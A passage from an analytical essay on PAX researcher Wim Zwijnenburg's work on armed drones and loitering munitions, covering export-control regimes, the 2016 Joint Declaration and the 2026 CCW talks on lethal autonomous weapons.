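A more radical version of the argument does justify that. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set it out in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. Supporters of autonomous weapons say the weapons should be compared with the humans who would otherwise decide, whose conduct is "not always a very high standard". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to make them obey the law of war. If such a machine obeyed it better than soldiers do, armies might have a duty to use it. Examples like the school roof can't refute this, because they show only that the decision is hard, and humans get hard decisions wrong too.

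Zwijnenburg and Oudes answered claims about precision by citing the laser-guided bombs of the 1991 Gulf War. Because those bombs were more accurate, air forces used them close to civilians, where they would not have risked an unguided bomb. Accuracy could not correct bad intelligence, so an accurate bomb could still hit the wrong building. They thought the number of civilian deaths "could perhaps increase" as a result, and wondered whether drones would have the same effect. This is plausible, but it was a conjecture. They admitted that nobody had the casualty figures needed to compare drones with the manned alternatives, and urged states to provide them.

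Bode and Watts address the Harop's abort button more directly than Zwijnenburg does. They argue that a person who approves a machine's suggestion may trust it too readily, especially under stress, or may not know enough about the situation to doubt it. In their longer study, they add that automation can reduce operators' tasks while requiring them to understand more, since they need to know where the system is likely to fail. The manufacturer of the Warmate, a Polish loitering munition, claims that one operator can control up to ten at once. An operator watching ten video feeds may have very little time to notice a civilian whose presence should stop the attack.

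Bode and Watts base this on research into how people work with automated systems in general, and they present it as a risk. They had not observed loitering munition crews. The closest case is a 2010 attack in Afghanistan, which Zwijnenburg and Oudes described in 2011. American helicopters fired on several cars after analysts, working partly from drone footage, concluded that the cars were carrying Taliban fighters. The passengers were civilians, including women and children, and an analysis attributed the mistake to information overload. Humans were in charge throughout, so the attack could support Arkin's argument as well as Bode and Watts's. Whether software would have prevented the mistake or led to it faster depends on how well it recognises civilians and whether the people using it have time to disagree with it.

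## What rules does he want, and how does this connect to the campaign against killer robots?

Zwijnenburg's proposals deal with the trade in armed drones and how states use them. His colleagues at PAX work on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Loitering munitions matter to both efforts, but so far neither set of rules covers them.

### Seven kilograms against five hundred

The best-known limit on drone exports comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement set up in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles able to deliver a nuclear warhead. As Zwijnenburg and Postma explain, it has two categories. Category I covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, and a member needs a very compelling reason to export one. Category II covers those with a range of at least 300 kilometres but a smaller payload, and its controls are much looser.

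The Kargu-2, the Turkish quadcopter from the Libyan case, falls outside both categories. The whole aircraft weighs seven kilograms, so its warhead must weigh less than 1.4 per cent of the Category I payload. It can fly for about half an hour, so to cover 300 kilometres it would have to average 600 kilometres an hour, far faster than any such quadcopter can fly. The anti-personnel munitions that Bode and Watts catalogued also fall outside both categories, since even the longest-ranged of them reach only 50 kilometres. The thresholds apply to each aircraft separately, so a shipment of ten thousand Kargu-2s would not meet them either.

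The Houthis' long-range drones easily meet the range threshold, but the Houthis built them with help from Iran, which doesn't belong to the MTCR. PAX also pointed out in 2023 that long-range kamikaze drones made from commercial components pose new problems for export controls.

Zwijnenburg and Postma wanted export law to count loitering munitions as drones. This wouldn't help with the MTCR, which treats drones and missiles alike and doesn't cover the Kargu-2 as either. It could matter under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, because its control list specifically includes drones designed or modified for military use. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids exports that might help the buyer break the law of war, but Zwijnenburg and Postma thought its category of "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" left out many other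 military drones. If exporters disagree about what a loitering munition is, one of them may assess a sale that another allows without assessment.

### The Joint Declaration and what came after

In February 2015 the Obama administration began requiring buyers of American drones to promise to follow international law when using them. It then sought other governments' support for common standards. In October 2016 the United States and 53 other states issued a Joint Declaration on the export and use of armed drones, with five principles covering international law, openness about exports and standards for use.

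Zwijnenburg and Postma called the declaration inadequate. They reported that civil society groups, whom the organisers had excluded from the negotiations, objected that the text was ambiguous, had loopholes and asked only for voluntary commitments. Even the governments taking part had little chance to change it. Zwijnenburg and Postma favoured a process open to all states. A 2017 study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had also favoured this.

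In 2018 they made five fairly modest recommendations. They asked for an expert overview of the risks, and for longer control lists with better risk assessments, so that officials licensing a sale would consider what the drone might do in the buyer's region. They also wanted a framework for drone exports and use, inclusive international talks, and governments willing to raise the subject in the UN General Assembly. None of the five recommendations mentions autonomy or human control. The closest is a suggestion that the framework could also help states explore future military technologies.

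By 2020 Zwijnenburg sounded less patient. When he and Jansen published their study of Yemen and Ukraine, PAX quoted him as saying that reality was "far ahead of the necessary international regulation". He added that export controls covered too few drones and too few countries to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. Alongside the findings, PAX made two requests that it took from a UN special rapporteur: a transparent international process to develop standards for using drones, and stronger means of holding states to account.

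The American government, by contrast, had loosened its rules in 2017 and proposed moving drones into a less restrictive MTCR category, reportedly under heavy pressure from manufacturers. In July 2020, without waiting for the other members, it began treating large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. In September 2025 it announced that it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft. None of these changes affected small loitering munitions, which the MTCR had never covered.

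American manufacturers argued that US restraint could send customers to China and Israel, which are not MTCR members and were selling drones with fewer restrictions. Zwijnenburg and Postma's own research partly supports this argument. Shared standards would solve the problem, but only if the big exporters accepted them. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. However, the Joint Declaration grew into draft international standards that stalled because states, including major producers, could not agree. PAX, writing as an organisation in 2023, was still more favourable than Zwijnenburg and Postma had been five years earlier, and called the process a "promising attempt".

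That text reported on a meeting at the UN in New York on 18 October 2023, which PAX organised with the Dutch government, UNIDIR and the Stimson Center, an American think tank. At the meeting, Zwijnenburg presented PAX's research on Iraq, and others described drone attacks in Nigeria and Yemen. Around the same time, Portugal announced talks on armed drones and a plan for a General Assembly resolution in 2024 on openness and accountability. Zwijnenburg also helped write up the Geneva roundtable on drones in Africa that December. PAX was still appealing to the General Assembly in October 2025, which suggests the revival it had hoped for was slow to come.

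### PAX's other campaign

After PAX helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, Zwijnenburg's colleagues did most of PAX's writing on autonomous weapons. Merel Ekelhof and Miriam Struyk set out eight objections to such weapons in *Deadly Decisions* in 2014. Frank Slijper and Daan Kayser wrote later reports, including Slijper's *Slippery Slope*.

Few documents connect Zwijnenburg to the campaign against killer robots. He co-wrote the 2011 report before the campaign existed, and he works for one of its founders. He and Postma thanked Slijper for his help with their 2018 report, which describes the debate over human control but doesn't call for a treaty. None of these documents show Zwijnenburg speaking for the campaign or taking part in the CCW talks. He and Oudes wrote in 2011 that decisions in war may never be left to computers, which is close to what the campaign later demanded,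 but the demand for a treaty comes from PAX and the campaign rather than from him.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons. In 2023 they told it to formulate elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and kept revising a draft.

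The usual proposal is to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Since 2021 the ICRC has wanted states to ban those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people, and to limit the targets, location and duration of use for the others. In August 2026 it urged states to keep the draft's prohibitions and not to narrow its definition (ICRC 2026).

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results and without a human operator intervening. This is much closer to the campaigners' broad definition than to Zwijnenburg and Postma's "full autonomy", because a weapon doesn't need to cope with a complex environment to qualify.

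The definition depends on what a weapon can do, which would be useful for a munition like the Kargu-2, since nobody can tell from the outside whether an operator approved an attack. But it may cover too much. The international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Without that condition, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could send data to it. A reconnaissance drone that passes coordinates to a loitering munition would be an obvious candidate. The definition also refers to deadly results, which makes it unclear whether it covers the Harpy, whose target is a radar, though an attack on a radar can kill its crew.

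Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as a good enough basis for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress the experts had made. Many governments took the same view of the draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's monitoring team, counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 70 CCW members, and 130 that had at some point expressed support for a binding treaty in general.

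Votes in the UN General Assembly are another measure of support. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour. A year later 166 states voted for a second, which led to consultations in New York in May 2025. Further resolutions followed, and the figure for 2026 was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly votes by majority, so no country has a veto. But its resolutions don't oblige any state to give up a weapon, so voting for one is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

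The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what would follow the expert group's expiring mandate. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number at around 100, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed.

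Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced the changes in the text. Supporters began with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, marking them as not yet agreed. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed, even though the CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

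Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meetings is hearsay. But the news agencies report the same outcome. States will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years and have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

Opinions differ on whether this counts as progress. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called it a significant achievement. He told AFP that the work ahead should establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). At least in his reading, then, the idea of banning some weapons and regulating the rest has survived. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).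 The campaign called the mandate "watered-down". The campaign is right on the central question, because a state that refused to negotiate a binding treaty in November can refuse again in 2028.

### Is existing law enough?

The states that resist a treaty argue, roughly, that the law of war already applies to every weapon. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, whether a person or a machine finds the target. An attack that cannot meet these requirements is already illegal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful. On this view, a treaty would either repeat the law or forbid weapons that could comply with it, including some that might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Løvold quotes a draft sentence from November, based on the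 same thinking, under which the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

Campaigners reply that these rules limit what an attack may do but don't clearly establish what a person must decide. A Harpy might hit a lawful target and harm no civilians, although nobody judged that attack at the time. Existing law doesn't obviously prohibit this. The two sides disagree about whether it should, and the answer depends on the moral case for human control as much as on the law. Article 36 doesn't settle the question either, because each government reviews its own weapons and few publish the results.

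If the objecting states believe that the law already requires adequate human judgement, they should lose little by writing this down. Their reluctance suggests that they think the law allows them more freedom, or that they want to keep that freedom while the technology develops. They may also fear that a treaty would bind them but not a rival who cheats. That fear is reasonable, because a weapon's wreckage doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target.

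Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, which is how governments negotiated the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Willing states could then agree on prohibitions without the consent of Russia and the United States. But those two countries make many of the weapons that would be covered, and they would probably not join, just as they did not join the two earlier treaties.

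### The strikes that neither would stop

Even a strict treaty on autonomy wouldn't cover attacks in which a person chooses the target and approves the strike, and most of Zwijnenburg's work on drones concerns attacks of this kind. The treaty wouldn't apply if an American pilot fired a missile from a Reaper at a suspected militant in Yemen, even if the killing were unlawful, or if a jihadist in Burkina Faso steered a small drone onto an army post by video. Zwijnenburg would still need the rules on exports and use that he has long been asking for.

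Export rules can keep a munition from a particular buyer, but they don't determine whether that buyer's soldiers will approve each attack. They also don't cover weapons that a country builds for itself, as Ukraine and Russia do on a large scale. A manufacturer may also deliver a munition that needs an operator's approval, then remove that requirement with a software update a year later. Unless the exporting government also controls the update, it will have approved a different weapon from the one the buyer ends up with.

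A government could join the two by attaching a condition to each sale. The 2015 American policy already made buyers promise to obey international law, and a similar promise could require a human to approve every attack. Officials could also examine what a munition can do before export and refuse to license versions that can attack without approval. Zwijnenburg's 2018 and 2020 recommendations include neither measure, although both would fit easily into the better risk assessments he and Postma wanted. Inspection would be more useful than a promise, because a seller is unlikely to find out whether the buyer kept it.
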